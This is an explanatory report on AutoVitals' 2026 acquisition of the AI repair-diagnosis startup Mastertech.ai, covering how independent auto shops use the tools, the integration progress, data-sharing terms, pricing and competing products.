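# AutoVitals' acquisition of Mastertech.ai: what was bought, how a repair shop uses it, and how to judge it

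## The two companies and the work of an independent repair shop

AutoVitals is a San Diego company that sells software to independent auto repair shops, meaning those outside the carmakers' dealer networks. Its best-known product is a digital vehicle inspection, a checklist with photos and notes that a technician fills in on a tablet and the shop sends to the customer. Mastertech.ai is a startup whose software uses AI to help independent shops diagnose faults, spot overdue maintenance and write estimates. AutoVitals announced on July 10, 2026 that it had acquired Mastertech.ai (AutoVitals, 2026).

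AutoVitals' software passes information about a car from the technician to the front desk, and from the front desk to the customer. Mastertech's software supplies information that the shop would otherwise have to look up or remember, such as the carmaker's test procedure for a fault or the date a fluid change was due. The easiest way to see why AutoVitals would want to own Mastertech is to follow one car through a shop.

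### One car's visit

Suppose a customer books in a nine-year-old sedan. The engine warning light is on and the car shakes when it idles. (The car is invented; the steps are ordinary.)

The service advisor receives customers, writes estimates and asks for approval. For each visit, the advisor opens a repair order, which will eventually record the complaint, findings, parts, labor and price. The shop keeps its repair orders, customer records and invoices in a shop management system, such as Protractor, Shop-Ware or Tekmetric. Identifix sells another, which it says also handles customer communications, inventory, purchases, labor times and billing. The advisor also records the vehicle identification number (VIN), a 17-character code that identifies the model and usually the engine, and so determines which of the carmaker's documents apply.

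Some shops start work before the car arrives. At Euro Car Doctor, featured in Ratchet+Wrench's *Artificial Intelligence*, staff collect license plates and VINs. An AI tool then compares each car's service history with the carmaker's maintenance schedule and loads the overdue and upcoming items before the appointment. Part of that history comes from CARFAX, which compiles service and accident records on individual vehicles. For the sedan, the comparison might find no record of a scheduled transmission fluid change. This is unrelated to the shaking, but the advisor will want to raise it.

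The car now goes to a technician, who inspects and diagnoses it. For the inspection, the technician works through the same checklist on every car, covering brake pads, tires, fluids and leaks, and photographs anything worn. Diagnosis means finding the cause of the customer's complaint, and it is much less predictable than inspection.

The technician plugs in a scan tool and reads the trouble codes, which are standardized codes that a car's computer stores when it detects a fault. The sedan has stored P0302, the code for a misfire in cylinder 2. A worn spark plug, a failed ignition coil, a clogged injector or low compression could each cause the misfire, so fitting a new coil based on the code alone might not fix it.

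So the technician reads the carmaker's service information, known as OEM (original equipment manufacturer) information, which covers procedures, specifications, wiring diagrams and maintenance schedules. There may also be a technical service bulletin, a carmaker's notice about a known fault in a model and how to repair it. If somebody in the shop has seen the same fault on the same engine, an old repair order may contain a confirmed fix, which is a repair recorded as having cured the fault. Once the technician has a likely cause, they test it. One common test is to swap the coil on cylinder 2 with its neighbor's and see whether the misfire moves with it. If it does, the coil is bad. If the technician skips the test and guesses wrong, the car returns with the same shake. The trade calls that a comeback, and the shop usually absorbs the cost.

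The advisor then prices the findings by looking up the parts and taking the hours from a labor guide, which lists a standard time for each job. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, a job listed at 1.2 hours comes to $180 in labor. Shops disagree about who should write the estimate. In December 2020, AutoVitals' *The Digital Shop® Blog* published a post about shops that keep their technicians out of estimate writing altogether. That decision affects who will use the estimate functions in a tool like Mastertech.

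The customer has to agree before the work starts. In California, customers are entitled to an estimate first, according to *Maintenance and repairs*, a consumer advice page from the state regulator, the Bureau of Automotive Repair. The shop sends the inspection, with its photos, alongside the estimate, and the customer approves all, some or none of the work. The owner of the sedan might approve the coil and spark plugs and postpone the transmission service. The technician does the approved work, the advisor takes payment, and the shop closes the repair order.

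A repair order is still useful after it is closed. The Bureau advises car owners to keep their copies as proof of warranty work and for when they sell the car. For the shop, the same record is the service history that an advisor will check at the next visit. It is also a small, inconclusive piece of evidence about what fixes a misfire on that engine. The order shows what the customer paid for, but the shop learns whether the repair worked only by testing the car afterwards or noticing that it never came back.

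### Where each product fits

The table matches the two products to those steps. It relies on AutoVitals' own descriptions of its platform and on the list of Mastertech functions that AutoVitals published after the acquisition. As of August 2026, AutoVitals had not yet combined the two products, so the columns describe them separately.

| Step | Who does it | AutoVitals | Mastertech |
|---|---|---|---|
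| Check-in | Service advisor | Shows the cars in the shop and their repair orders on its main screen, Today's Vehicle Page | Lists overdue maintenance from the carmaker's schedule, CARFAX history and shop records |
| Inspection | Technician | Provides the checklist, photos and notes | — |
| Diagnosis | Technician | Carries messages between technician and advisor | Searches OEM service information and bulletins in plain language; adds repair-order data from participating shops |
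| Estimate | Usually the service advisor | Passes recommended work from the inspection to the shop management system, where a connection exists | Drafts estimates from past repair orders; suggests services that customers often buy together |
| Approval | Customer | Sends the inspection and status updates | — |
| Repair | Technician | Tracks the car's progress | Supplies procedures, specifications and fluid data |
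| After closing | Service advisor | Sends service reminders | Can use the repair order as history |

Neither product replaces the shop management system, which still holds the repair order and produces the invoice. Their usefulness therefore depends on how well they exchange data with it. Without a connection, someone has to type the technician's recommendations into the inspection and again into the estimate. AutoVitals announced in July 2021 that its connection with Tekmetric had removed this double entry by automatically sending recommended work from the inspection back to Tekmetric.

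The table also suggests why AutoVitals bought Mastertech.ai. It shows that AutoVitals' software covers communication well but offers little for work that requires knowledge of the car. A technician can use the software to photograph a leaking hose, but a photograph won't help them work out why cylinder 2 misfires. Competitors can also match the inspection and messaging features. Identifix's *ShopCentral powers the future of enterprise repair networks* advertises digital inspections with photos and videos, live status updates and approval tools, all inside a shop management system.

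### AutoVitals and its owner

Uwe Kleinschmidt founded AutoVitals. *AutoVitals Inc*, a company-directory entry on Built In, gives the founding year as 2009 and lists 83 employees. The company was based in Goleta, California, when it announced a growth investment from Tritium Partners on October 31, 2019 (AutoVitals, 2019). Tritium is a private equity firm, which buys stakes in companies with its investors' money and hopes to sell them later at a profit. Jon Belmonte, a former chief executive of the software company Active Network, took over as CEO, and Kleinschmidt became chief innovation officer. Belmonte said AutoVitals would grow both through its own sales and "opportunistically through M&A", meaning by buying other companies.

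On January 5, 2021, AutoVitals announced its first acquisition since Tritium's investment (AutoVitals, 2021). It bought BayIQ, a Phoenix company founded in 2016 that ran loyalty programs, service reminders and email and text marketing for tire and repair shops. Mergr's *AutoVitals Mergers & Acquisitions*, an entry in a directory of deals, still listed only that purchase as of December 2025, which would make Mastertech the second. BayIQ extended what AutoVitals already did, since its software brings customers back to the shop, while Mastertech takes the company into the repair work itself.

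In both its 2019 and 2021 announcements, AutoVitals claimed that its products often raise a shop's annual revenue by 25 to 100%. It didn't say how many shops it measured or over what period, and it didn't compare them with similar shops that didn't use the software. Shops that buy new software are often changing other things at the same time, so the range is best read as advertising, and the company's claims about Mastertech call for similar caution.

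Tritium probably still owns at least part of AutoVitals, but the evidence is thin. AutoVitals never published the size of Tritium's stake, and the amount invested was not announced either, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *AutoVitals gets investment from Tritium Partners* (2019). The firm takes both majority and minority positions and generally invests $20 million to $100 million in companies with revenues of $5 million to $75 million, according to Tritium Partners' *About Us*. Those are its current criteria, so they give only a rough idea of the scale of the 2019 deal. Another directory entry, Private Equity Info's *AutoVitals*, listed Tritium as the owner in May 2026 but left the fields for investment date, exit date and status blank. AutoVitals quoted a Tritium principal when it bought BayIQ but did not mention the firm in the Mastertech announcement. The omission could reflect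 a change in ownership or only a change in who wrote the announcement.

Private equity firms usually sell their companies after some years, and nearly seven had passed between Tritium's investment and the Mastertech deal. A new owner could change prices or drop a planned feature, so a shop about to sign a long contract has good reason to ask who owns AutoVitals and what happens to the contract if the owner changes.

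On March 10, 2026, four months before the acquisition, AutoVitals (2026) announced Stephen Kriter as chairman and CEO. Kriter has spent more than 20 years in automotive technology, at companies including ADP, Solera, Audatex and Hollander, and came from Neon One, which sells software to nonprofits. Jennifer Thronson, who ran BayIQ when AutoVitals bought it, remained chief operating officer. In August 2026, AutoVitals' *Our Mission* page no longer listed Kleinschmidt among the company's leaders. According to *Uwe Kleinschmidt*, a profile page on me.sh, he is now chief executive of AutoTechIQ, which connects motorists with repair shops.

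### Mastertech.ai before the sale

Linda Gray came to car repair from Microsoft, where she was a principal engineer and led teams on Outlook, Teams and Xbox Live, according to Gain Traction, a podcast for tire and repair businesses. Her co-founder, David Forman, brought the knowledge of the trade. *Investment Spotlight* (Veltri, 2024) reports that he had 20 years in the industry as a shop owner and an ASE Master Technician, the top general certification for American mechanics. The pair interviewed a dozen shops about their problems before building much. They then went through Founder University, a course for new startups run by the investment firm LAUNCH, and released a first version and signed their first customer during the course.

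They also got their first known outside money there, though the amount is unclear. Gray pitched the company to Jason Calacanis, LAUNCH's founder, on This Week in Startups on April 17, 2024. The episode's title, *Startup pitch competition! Jason invests $25K into one of three founders* (2024), gives the investment as $25,000, while Veltri, writing for LAUNCH itself, puts the investment made in that episode at $125,000. The larger sum may include a later installment, but neither source explains the difference, and by either figure the company was very small.

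The product Veltri describes was a reference assistant. A technician scanned the VIN, entered a symptom or the customer's complaint, and got step-by-step guidance in a chat window, based on the carmaker's specifications and adjusted to the technician's experience. The version for repair shops came out on May 1, 2024, and the founders planned another for car owners who do their own maintenance. Veltri's case for the product was that qualified technicians are scarce and may face up to 60,000 different vehicle models, too many for anyone to remember in detail.

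On Gain Traction, Gray presented a different source of help, the shop's own repair history. The software looked for patterns in a shop's past repair orders and pointed technicians to the most likely causes of a fault. Gray described this as "immortalizing your best master technician's knowledge", which has obvious appeal for a shop whose most experienced mechanic is about to retire. But a shop's records cannot help with a repair it has not done, and a shop that works on every make may see a particular fault on a particular engine only once a year, or never.

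With Mastertech.ai, a technician diagnosing the sedan's misfire can search many shops' records instead of only one shop's. By October 2024, when Gray returned for This Week in Startups' *AI-Driven Auto Shops with Mastertech.ai and Data Observability with Monte Carlo* (2024), the product combined carmakers' information with contributions from a wider community of technicians. In the 2026 announcement, AutoVitals described a "growing database of real-world repair orders", and its product page attributes the diagnostic data to participating shops.

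In these accounts, neither company says how many shops use Mastertech. When AutoVitals announced the deal, it also did not give the size of the database or a founding date, and it did not mention any funding after 2024. It called Gray "founder and CEO" and left Forman out, so it is unclear whether he was still involved by then. The number of participating shops matters much more to a buyer than the founding date, because a pool of repair orders is only useful to a shop if it covers the cars that shop sees. A shop that specializes in older European diesels, for example, should ask Mastertech how many closed repair orders it holds for those engines and how many of them count as confirmed fixes.

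## What AutoVitals bought and what it has delivered

AutoVitals announced "the acquisition of Mastertech.ai" without explaining the legal form of the purchase. It could have bought the whole company, with its debts and contracts, or only the software and customer list. Under the *Mastertech.ai Platform and Shop Connect Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on July 15, AutoVitals, Inc. owns and operates both the Mastertech software and Shop Connect, the program through which shops share data from past repair orders. No separate Mastertech company is a party to the terms, so subscribing shops now deal directly with AutoVitals.

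### The software, the data and the founder

Carmakers own much of what a technician reads in Mastertech, including procedures and wiring diagrams, and license it to software companies, so AutoVitals did not acquire ownership of that content. The terms contain copyright notices for Chrysler (FCA), Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Jaguar, Land Rover, Mazda, Nissan, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, but not for BMW, Mercedes-Benz or Kia. That doesn't prove the content is missing, but a shop that works mostly on German cars should look up a few of them in a demonstration before it signs. Some licenses also have geographic limits. Subaru's excludes Canada and Mexico, although AutoVitals has customers in Canada.

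AutoVitals controls the pool of repair data but can't be sure of keeping the data in it. A shop joins Shop Connect automatically when it signs the contract and can leave at any time by sending an email, after which AutoVitals has 30 days to remove the shop's data. The same deadline applies when a subscription ends, unless the shop agrees in writing to let AutoVitals keep its data. If many Mastertech customers left after the sale, the pool would shrink and the product would get worse for those who stayed, so AutoVitals has a commercial reason to treat Mastertech customers well.

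Each shared record summarizes the customer's concern, the cause and the correction, and lists the car's year, make, model and engine, along with the parts and labor. AutoVitals says it removes names, VINs and invoice amounts. In the announcement, AutoVitals wrote of "confirmed repair data", but the terms do not list whether the car came back. "Confirmed" may therefore mean only that a shop did the repair and closed the order, not that the repair is known to have fixed the fault.

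The terms license Mastertech "solely for your personal, non-commercial purposes", which looks like a mistake because it would rule out using it in a repair shop. The wording may be left over from a version for car owners that, according to Veltri, the founders were planning in 2024. AutoVitals is unlikely to enforce the clause against paying shops, and the main service agreement overrides the terms where the two conflict, but a shop can reasonably ask for a sentence in that agreement that permits business use. The terms also let AutoVitals transfer its side of the contract to another company, such as a buyer of AutoVitals, but don't let the shop transfer its own.

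AutoVitals also gained Linda Gray, who joined "to help guide product strategy" and to oversee the integration of the two products. AutoVitals didn't mention any other Mastertech employee. In such a small company, the founder may know the software better than anyone else, so the integration could depend heavily on whether she stays.

### Reasons, promises and omissions

Kriter, AutoVitals' chief executive, said the company bought Mastertech to put AI into "every workflow" in the shop, supporting the staff's expertise rather than replacing it. Another reason he gave was that cars are getting more complex while customers expect faster service. He also expected shops to become "more profitable", but gave no figures and no results from shops that already used Mastertech. Gray's reason for the deal was that AutoVitals can offer the product to far more shops than her startup could reach.

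AutoVitals made modest promises to customers. Mastertech customers could keep using the product as before, with no interruption and no obligation to adopt AutoVitals. AutoVitals customers would later be able to add Mastertech. In a Q&A page published with the announcement, AutoVitals specified that this would be a paid add-on and that shops could keep their existing setup without it.

AutoVitals didn't disclose the purchase price or whether it paid in cash or shares. Nor did it disclose Mastertech's revenue, its number of employees or the price of the add-on. AutoVitals might have paid a large sum for a growing business, or a small one for a product and the engineer who built it. The little that is known about Mastertech's early funding doesn't show which, because a company's value can change a lot in two years.

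### Why the announcement has two dates

AutoVitals (2026) issued the release about the deal through ACCESS Newswire on July 10, 2026, but the copy on its own website is dated March 10, 2026. AutoVitals' actual March 10 announcement was about Kriter's appointment and didn't mention Mastertech. Whoever prepared the July release probably started from the March one and forgot to change the date.

The rest of the evidence fits a July date. AutoVitals had the questions-and-answers page online by July 11, the new terms took effect on July 15, and in early August the company was still calling the purchase its most recent investment. The error matters when judging how fast AutoVitals works, because the first joint feature came out in September, less than three months after the actual announcement but about six months after March.

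### The July plan and the September release

AutoVitals set out a two-phase plan without dates. The first phase would "likely" bring OEM service information, CARFAX service history and recommendations for overdue maintenance into AutoVitals. The second would add diagnostics and support for parts and labor. The eventual goal was to make everything in Mastertech available inside AutoVitals.

AutoVitals delivered the diagnostic part first. In its release notes for September, AutoVitals (2026) reported a new Mastertech tab on Today's Vehicle Page. The tab is inside the repair order, next to the tabs for the work order, service history and inspection reports. It opens the Mastertech chat, where a user can ask questions about that car. (The release notes call this "vehicle chat", which is also the name of an older AutoVitals feature for messages between staff.) The tab appears once the repair order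 has a number and a VIN. AutoVitals offered it only to shops that use both products and run Protractor or Shop-Ware as their shop management system.

AutoVitals didn't explain why it changed the order. The most likely reason is that the chat was easier to connect, since it already existed and AutoVitals only had to open it in a tab for the right car. Overdue maintenance takes more work because a recommendation is of little use until it reaches the inspection and the estimate, which each shop management system handles differently.

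The original first phase would have helped service advisors most, by giving them overdue services to offer at check-in. The chat instead mainly helps technicians, who may not have it where they work. AutoVitals put the tab on Today's Vehicle Page, but technicians do their inspections in a separate tablet app. The September notes don't mention that app. A shop should find out whether technicians can open the chat on the tablet or have to leave the car and use a computer.

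The restriction to two management systems excludes many shops. AutoVitals' *What Comes Next?*, an undated page for prospective customers, lists 15 systems or families of systems that connect to AutoVitals, including R.O. Writer, NAPA TRACS and several Mitchell1 products. The list omits Tekmetric, which has connected to AutoVitals since 2021. Protractor and Shop-Ware could still account for a large share of AutoVitals' customers, but the company doesn't publish that share.

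The table compares the July plan with what AutoVitals had reported by November 29, 2026. "Pending" means AutoVitals had announced the item but not reported delivering it. Mastertech's own product already offers these functions, so only their addition to AutoVitals is pending.

| Item | Promised in July 2026 | Status on November 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mastertech as a separate product | Continues as before | No change to the product announced; new terms since July 15 |
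| Diagnostic help inside AutoVitals | Second phase | Delivered in September as the Mastertech chat, for shops with both products on Protractor or Shop-Ware |
| OEM service information inside AutoVitals | "Likely" first phase | Pending as a separate function; the chat may provide some of it |
| CARFAX history inside AutoVitals | "Likely" first phase | Pending |
| Overdue maintenance inside AutoVitals | "Likely" first phase | Pending |
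| Parts and labor support inside AutoVitals | Second phase | Pending |
| Paid add-on for existing AutoVitals customers | At an unspecified time | No price or general launch date announced |
| Tab for other shop management systems | No specific promise | Not announced |

The release notes had no entries for October or November, so AutoVitals may have been slow to update them. A shop can check by asking for a demonstration of the pending functions on its own management system. Until it has seen them work there, it should judge Mastertech as a separate product that staff open in another window, and pay no extra for the integration.

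Even shops that have the tab can't use it for a car until they open a repair order. If a shop does that only at check-in, an advisor who wants to ask about the nine-year-old sedan the day before it arrives has to use Mastertech separately.

### Who is responsible for the rest

On August 4, between the announcement and the first joint feature, AutoVitals appointed Nolan Martin as chief product officer, in charge of product strategy, the development plan and its execution (AutoVitals, 2026). He has more than 30 years of experience in technology, including software for customer relationships, payments and website content. AutoVitals didn't mention any background in vehicle diagnostics, so he will probably rely on Gray for that.

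It is unclear how Gray and Martin divide the work. In July, Gray was to "help guide product strategy", and a month later Martin became responsible for all of it. AutoVitals didn't mention Gray in the August announcement or say whom she reports to. She may simply run the Mastertech side under him, which would be ordinary after a small acquisition. But requests that Mastertech customers used to take to the founder may now have to compete with every other demand on AutoVitals' developers.

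Jennifer Thronson moved from chief operating officer to chief revenue officer, with responsibility for sales and marketing. AutoVitals promoted Cory Berg to chief technology officer, and he continues to lead engineering. Ron Schooler stayed on as chief financial officer. AutoVitals didn't name a new chief operating officer.

### Whether AutoVitals needed to buy

AutoVitals was already building AI features. In February 2026, it launched Otto Notes, which rewrites technicians' inspection notes in language customers can follow (AutoVitals, 2026). Otto Campaigns followed in March and drafts marketing text messages from a short description. Both features work on text the shop supplies, which is a routine task for a language model.

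A diagnostic assistant is harder to build because it needs reliable facts about particular cars. AutoVitals would have had to license information from carmakers, connect to CARFAX and persuade shops to share their repair data. It had a head start on the repair data because its software already receives repair orders from its customers' management systems, but its contracts may not have allowed it to pool them. Buying Mastertech probably saved time, but without the price it is impossible to judge whether it saved money.

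AutoVitals could have formed a partnership instead, as it already has with Tekmetric. In October 2025, AutoVitals (2025) announced that appointments booked through its scheduler would appear in Tekmetric's calendar, so advisors would not have to enter them twice. UVeye, which makes drive-through AI inspection systems, also used a partnership to get the vehicle history it needed. According to AftermarketInsight's *UVeye integrates Carfax service and recall data into inspection workflow*, dealerships in a Carfax program can see maintenance records and recalls on UVeye's inspection screen.

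A partnership could have produced the September tab, which opens one product inside the other for shops that already use both. AutoVitals still had good reasons to buy Mastertech. As the owner, it can decide what Mastertech's developers work on first, set the price, and keep a competitor from buying the company. For a shop, ownership matters only if it leads to something a partnership would not have delivered, such as an overdue transmission service that passes from Mastertech's list to the inspection and then to the estimate without anyone retyping it.

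AutoVitals acquired a pool of repair data along with the software that searches it. Fullbay, which sells management software to shops that repair heavy-duty trucks, already had more than ten years of repair data but lacked predictive technology. Its system covers over 5,000 shops and $6.5 billion a year in service orders and parts. On March 25, 2026, Fullbay (2026) announced that it had bought Pitstop, whose software monitors vehicles and predicts failures.

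In the same announcement, Fullbay promoted its vice president of product, Scott Gordon, to chief product officer. It quoted Pitstop's founder, Shiva Bhardwaj, but didn't say what position he would hold, if any. AutoVitals was clearer about the role of Mastertech.ai's founder, and it hired its product chief from outside.

Fullbay also claimed that Pitstop identifies potential failures with "more than 94% accuracy". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. If 2 trucks in every 100 break down in a given month, a system that never predicts a breakdown would be 98% accurate but useless. A fleet manager would need to know what share of real breakdowns Pitstop caught and how many of its warnings were false alarms.

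Diesel Laptops bought Preteckt for a similar purpose. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Diesel Laptops acquires Preteckt for remote vehicle monitoring*, Diesel Laptops already provided diagnostics and repair plans for trucks in the shop and wanted to do the same for trucks on the road. Preteckt's software monitors vehicles remotely and emails repair plans to technicians. The deal gave Diesel Laptops a source of live vehicle data and customers who were mainly transit and coach bus operators. Fleet Maintenance didn't report a price or any staff moves.

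Both truck deals concern vehicles that send data as they drive. A fleet owner loses money whenever a truck is off the road, so a week's warning can be worth a lot, and the owner can order the truck into the shop. An independent car shop may see a given car twice a year and know nothing about it between visits. Mastertech helps the shop find information faster once a car has a reported problem or is due for service. So a car shop could learn little about whether Mastertech works from success at predicting truck failures.

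Fullbay also has a technical advantage because it owns the management system where its customers keep their service orders, so it can turn a Pitstop warning into a service request within its own software. AutoVitals has to build and maintain a connection to each management system its customers use, and most of these belong to other companies. This is probably why the Mastertech tab started with only two systems.

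The truck deals show that other repair-software companies have also bought AI firms, but they don't show that buying works better than building or licensing. Fullbay and Diesel Laptops described what they expected from their purchases before either had results to report. Acquisitions also tend to get more attention than the alternatives, since a company that licenses the same technology may never announce it.

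## Choosing the tool and connecting the shop's data

A shop considering Mastertech should first check which shop management system it has. That system determines whether staff can open Mastertech inside AutoVitals, and probably how much of the shop's own history Mastertech can read.

### Which shops can use it

The Mastertech tab requires AutoVitals and either Protractor or Shop-Ware. Other shops have to open Mastertech in a separate window, and it is harder to find out which management systems work with it there. Shop-Ware's *Our Partners* lists Mastertech.ai, so a Shop-Ware shop can expect some connection even without AutoVitals. On its product page, AutoVitals promises to combine a shop's service history with CARFAX records, but it doesn't list the systems that can supply that history, so a shop on Tekmetric or NAPA TRACS will have to ask whether its system can.

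AutoVitals' *Partner Integration* includes Tekmetric and WinWorks, but an existing connection that sends inspection findings to a shop's management system doesn't necessarily let Mastertech read the old repair orders stored there.

Without access to the shop's records, Mastertech could probably still search carmakers' procedures, because that search depends only on which car is in the bay. But it couldn't draft an estimate from the shop's past jobs. It might also list the sedan's transmission service as overdue even though the shop did the work last spring.

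AutoVitals doesn't explain why the tab needs both a repair order number and a VIN. The VIN probably identifies the exact version of the car, since a misfire test for a four-cylinder sedan may be wrong for the six-cylinder version of the same model. The repair order number probably ties the chat to one visit. If the VIN is wrong, staff have to correct it in Protractor or Shop-Ware, because AutoVitals makes that field read-only on Today's Vehicle Page for cars that come from a management system. A shop whose advisors often skip the VIN should fix that before paying for the tab.

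A connection can also leave staff with manual steps. In the Protractor link that AutoVitals (2020) described, a green bar marked finished jobs only after someone pressed a work-order update button. AutoVitals may have improved the link since then, so a demonstration should use the shop's own management system and show which steps are still manual.

### What it costs

AutoVitals' product page for Mastertech lists no price, but visitors can book a demonstration there. Mastertech.ai has its own website, which is worth checking for a price before the sales call.

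Competitors' prices give a rough idea of the market. MECH AI sells an AI diagnostic assistant for $59.99 a month for a whole shop. MECH AI's *Mitchell 1 Alternative* puts the price of ProDemand, Mitchell 1's repair information service, at $169 per technician per month. At that price, a shop with three technicians would pay $507 a month, but the figure comes from a competitor, so a shop should get its own quote. Autoflow's *Pricing* lists plans for inspection and customer communication at $249.99 and $349.99 a month.

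The net cost of Mastertech also depends on which subscriptions the shop can cancel. At a hypothetical price of $200 a month, the three-technician shop would save $307 a month if it dropped ProDemand, but spend an extra $200 if it had to keep ProDemand for makes that Mastertech covers poorly. Some of Mastertech's functions may also duplicate what the shop already has. For example, Tekmetric's *Pricing* lists a labor guide, fluid specifications and VIN decoding among the features of its management system.

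### What the alternatives do better

Most competing products combine carmakers' information with records of past repairs and a search function that accepts ordinary language. They differ in how much data they have and where a technician can use it.

Unlike AutoVitals, Solera, which owns Identifix, publishes the size of its collection. *Identifix’s Direct-Hit® Mobile Brings OEM Repair Manuals to the Bay* (2026) reports more than 3 million technician-confirmed fixes, which technicians can search on a phone beside the car, along with carmakers' manuals and wiring diagrams. That would average about 50 fixes for each of the 60,000 vehicle models Veltri mentioned, though common cars will have many more and rare ones perhaps none.

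Use of Solera's app is low relative to its number of activations. The company reports over 25,000 activations by shops and dealerships and over 40,000 vehicle lookups a month, which is fewer than two lookups a month per activation. A busy shop that relied on the app would look up far more vehicles. Many activations may be dormant, or technicians may still do most of their searching on a computer.

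ALLDATA's main attraction is unedited information from carmakers. It claims daily updates, coverage of 95% of vehicles on the road and more than 115,000 shops as users. On November 2, ALLDATA (2026) announced a link with Autel, which makes scan tools. The link lets technicians with some Autel tablets go straight from a trouble code to the carmaker's diagnostic information. For the sedan, a technician could read P0302 and open the right test without typing anything. AutoVitals doesn't list a scan-tool connection among Mastertech's functions, so a shop that already owns one of these tablets and subscribes to ALLDATA has a good reason to try the link first.

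Mitchell 1 has an advantage with Shop-Ware users. Subscribers can open ProDemand from inside Shop-Ware, according to Auto Service World's *Shop-Ware announces integration with Mitchell1 ProDemand*. Because these subscribers already have carmakers' information close to the repair order, Mastertech would have to justify its price mainly through pooled repairs, maintenance recommendations and estimates. Even MECH AI credits ProDemand with deep carmaker data and professionally edited flowcharts, and says its own product has somewhat less depth on unusual vehicles.

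Bosch plans to add an AI assistant to ESI[tronic], its diagnostic software, at the end of 2026. Shops with the Advanced and Master packages will get it at no extra cost, according to AftermarketInsight's *Bosch adds AI assistant to its diagnostic software*. S&P Global reports that at a trade show in November 2025, Bosch had already shown Super Technician, an assistant that draws on the company's worldwide records of repair problems and solutions. A shop that already pays for one of those packages could reasonably wait a few weeks and test the assistant before buying anything else.

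Tekmetric is the most direct challenger because its customers keep their repair orders in its system. On November 3, Tekmetric (2026) opened early access to Repair Guide, which displays licensed carmaker procedures, wiring diagrams and bulletins inside the repair order. For example, a technician can ask what commonly causes a misfire on an Audi SQ5 and get an answer with the carmaker's procedure attached. The first version covers BMW, Mini, Audi, Volkswagen, Mercedes, Land Rover, Jaguar and Porsche. Only shops with at least 25% of their repair orders on those makes are eligible, and they get a free 30-day trial. For a Tekmetric shop that specializes in German cars, Repair Guide looks like a better first choice than Mastertech, whose terms contain no license notices for BMW or Mercedes-Benz. A shop that mostly repairs Toyotas and Fords can't use Repair Guide yet, although Tekmetric plans to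 add makes during 2027.

Tekmetric also pools data. Repair Guide can suggest labor times based on hours logged at Tekmetric shops. A separate benchmarking tool uses combined data from more than 15,000 shops, according to AftermarketInsight's *Workshop solutions firm Tekmetric launches benchmarking tool for auto repair shops*. Tekmetric hasn't announced a searchable pool of past fixes, but it has plenty of repair orders to build one from.

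In estimates, AutoVitals competes with AutoTechIQ, a company led by AutoVitals' founder, Uwe Kleinschmidt. AutoTechIQ launched AutoQuoteIQ in March 2026. According to S&P Global, the tool drafts estimates from a shop's history and millions of work orders.

The best reason to choose Mastertech over all of these is that it covers diagnosis, overdue maintenance and estimates in one product. That will appeal most to a shop that already uses AutoVitals with Protractor or Shop-Ware and doesn't have a repair information service it likes.

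### Whether a general chatbot would do

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude costs little and can do part of the job. Given the code P0302, it will list the usual causes of a misfire and explain how to swap the coils. It usually won't have the carmaker's torque figure for that engine, the correct wiring diagram or last month's bulletin, because carmakers license this material to paying users. Some of this material ends up on forums, so a chatbot may be right about a common car, but it can sound just as confident when it is wrong about a rare one. It also can't see the shop's repair orders unless someone connects or uploads them.

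The gap is narrowing, mostly because vendors now sell a general model and repair data together. MECH AI, which costs $59.99 a month, advertises "a frontier AI diagnostic assistant" alongside carmakers' wiring and parts data. As more products include a capable chatbot, the repair data becomes a better basis for choosing between them than the chatbot.

Shops can't easily close the rest of the gap themselves. Under the AutoVitals terms, they may not copy Mastertech content without permission, so pasting a carmaker's procedure into another chatbot could break the contract. They also may not search Mastertech with outside software or AI agents, except for ordinary web browsers. It is unclear how that rule applies to a browser with a built-in AI agent.

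### What goes into Mastertech

AutoVitals names the sources in the table on its product page. The last column gives the main weakness of each.

| Source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carmakers | Procedures, specifications, wiring diagrams, bulletins and maintenance schedules | Coverage depends on licenses for each make |
| MOTOR, a publisher of automotive data | Labor guides | Standard times may not match the shop's own |
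| CARFAX | Service history from elsewhere | Misses work that nobody reported |
| The shop's own records | Past repair orders and service dates | Needs access to the management system |
| Other participating shops | Past faults, repairs, parts and labor | Number of shops unknown |

Shops can also get some of this data from other tools. ALLDATA, for instance, includes CARFAX service history and recalls in its shop management system.

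CARFAX also relies on contributions, building its service history from transactions that businesses report to it. *ALLDATA partners with Carfax to boost shop revenues*, an older Vehicle Service Pros article, put the total at more than 3.5 billion. A shop may have to report its own work in return. Under CARFAX Canada's *Terms and Conditions for Repair Shops*, shops supply data on every car they repair, identified by its VIN. US shops sign different terms and should read them, because AutoVitals' promise to remove VINs applies to Shop Connect, not to data the shop sends to CARFAX.

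### Who sees the shop's repairs

Under the AutoVitals terms, only shops that take part in Shop Connect can see the pooled repairs, and only in the Mastertech app while looking for help with a diagnosis or for the usual parts and labor on a job. AutoVitals promises never to share the data with car owners who do their own repairs. It may show combined labor hours for a state or region only if at least five shops there take part. A nearby competitor shouldn't be able to see what a shop charged or identify its jobs.

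Customers' details are most likely to slip through in free text. If a technician writes "Mrs. Alvarez says it shakes more after her son drives it," AutoVitals has to find and remove the name. AutoVitals accepts no liability if it makes a mistake, and the shop agrees to cover AutoVitals' losses from claims connected with the shop's participation. Technicians should therefore keep customers' names out of their notes.

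A shop can opt out of the data pool, but the terms are inconsistent about what happens if it does. AutoVitals promises in one clause that opting out won't affect the use of Mastertech, but in another it restricts the pooled data to active participants. A shop that opts out should expect to lose access to the other shops' repair data, and it can reasonably ask for a lower price.

The terms don't specify whether AutoVitals may train AI models on the shop's data. This matters most when a shop leaves. If Mastertech looks up matching repair orders each time someone asks a question, AutoVitals can remove a shop's records from future answers by deleting them. But training uses the records to adjust the numbers inside a model, and deleting the records afterwards doesn't undo those adjustments.

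AutoVitals' *Privacy Policy* (2021), written mainly for car owners, doesn't mention AI training either, but it lets AutoVitals use information to "measure and improve" its services, which is broad enough to include training. It also allows deleted information to stay in backups for up to 90 days, whereas AutoVitals promises to delete Shop Connect data within 30. The Mastertech terms link to a privacy policy at a different address, so a shop should get the current version and ask for written answers about AI training and data deletion.

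AutoVitals' promise to delete data is still better than what some vendors offer. Bay-Master (2025), another software vendor, claims ownership of anonymized data and the right to use it for any lawful purpose, even after the customer leaves. But AutoVitals' main service agreement overrides the Mastertech terms, so a similar clause there would weaken the promise.

### Carmakers' licenses and right-to-repair law

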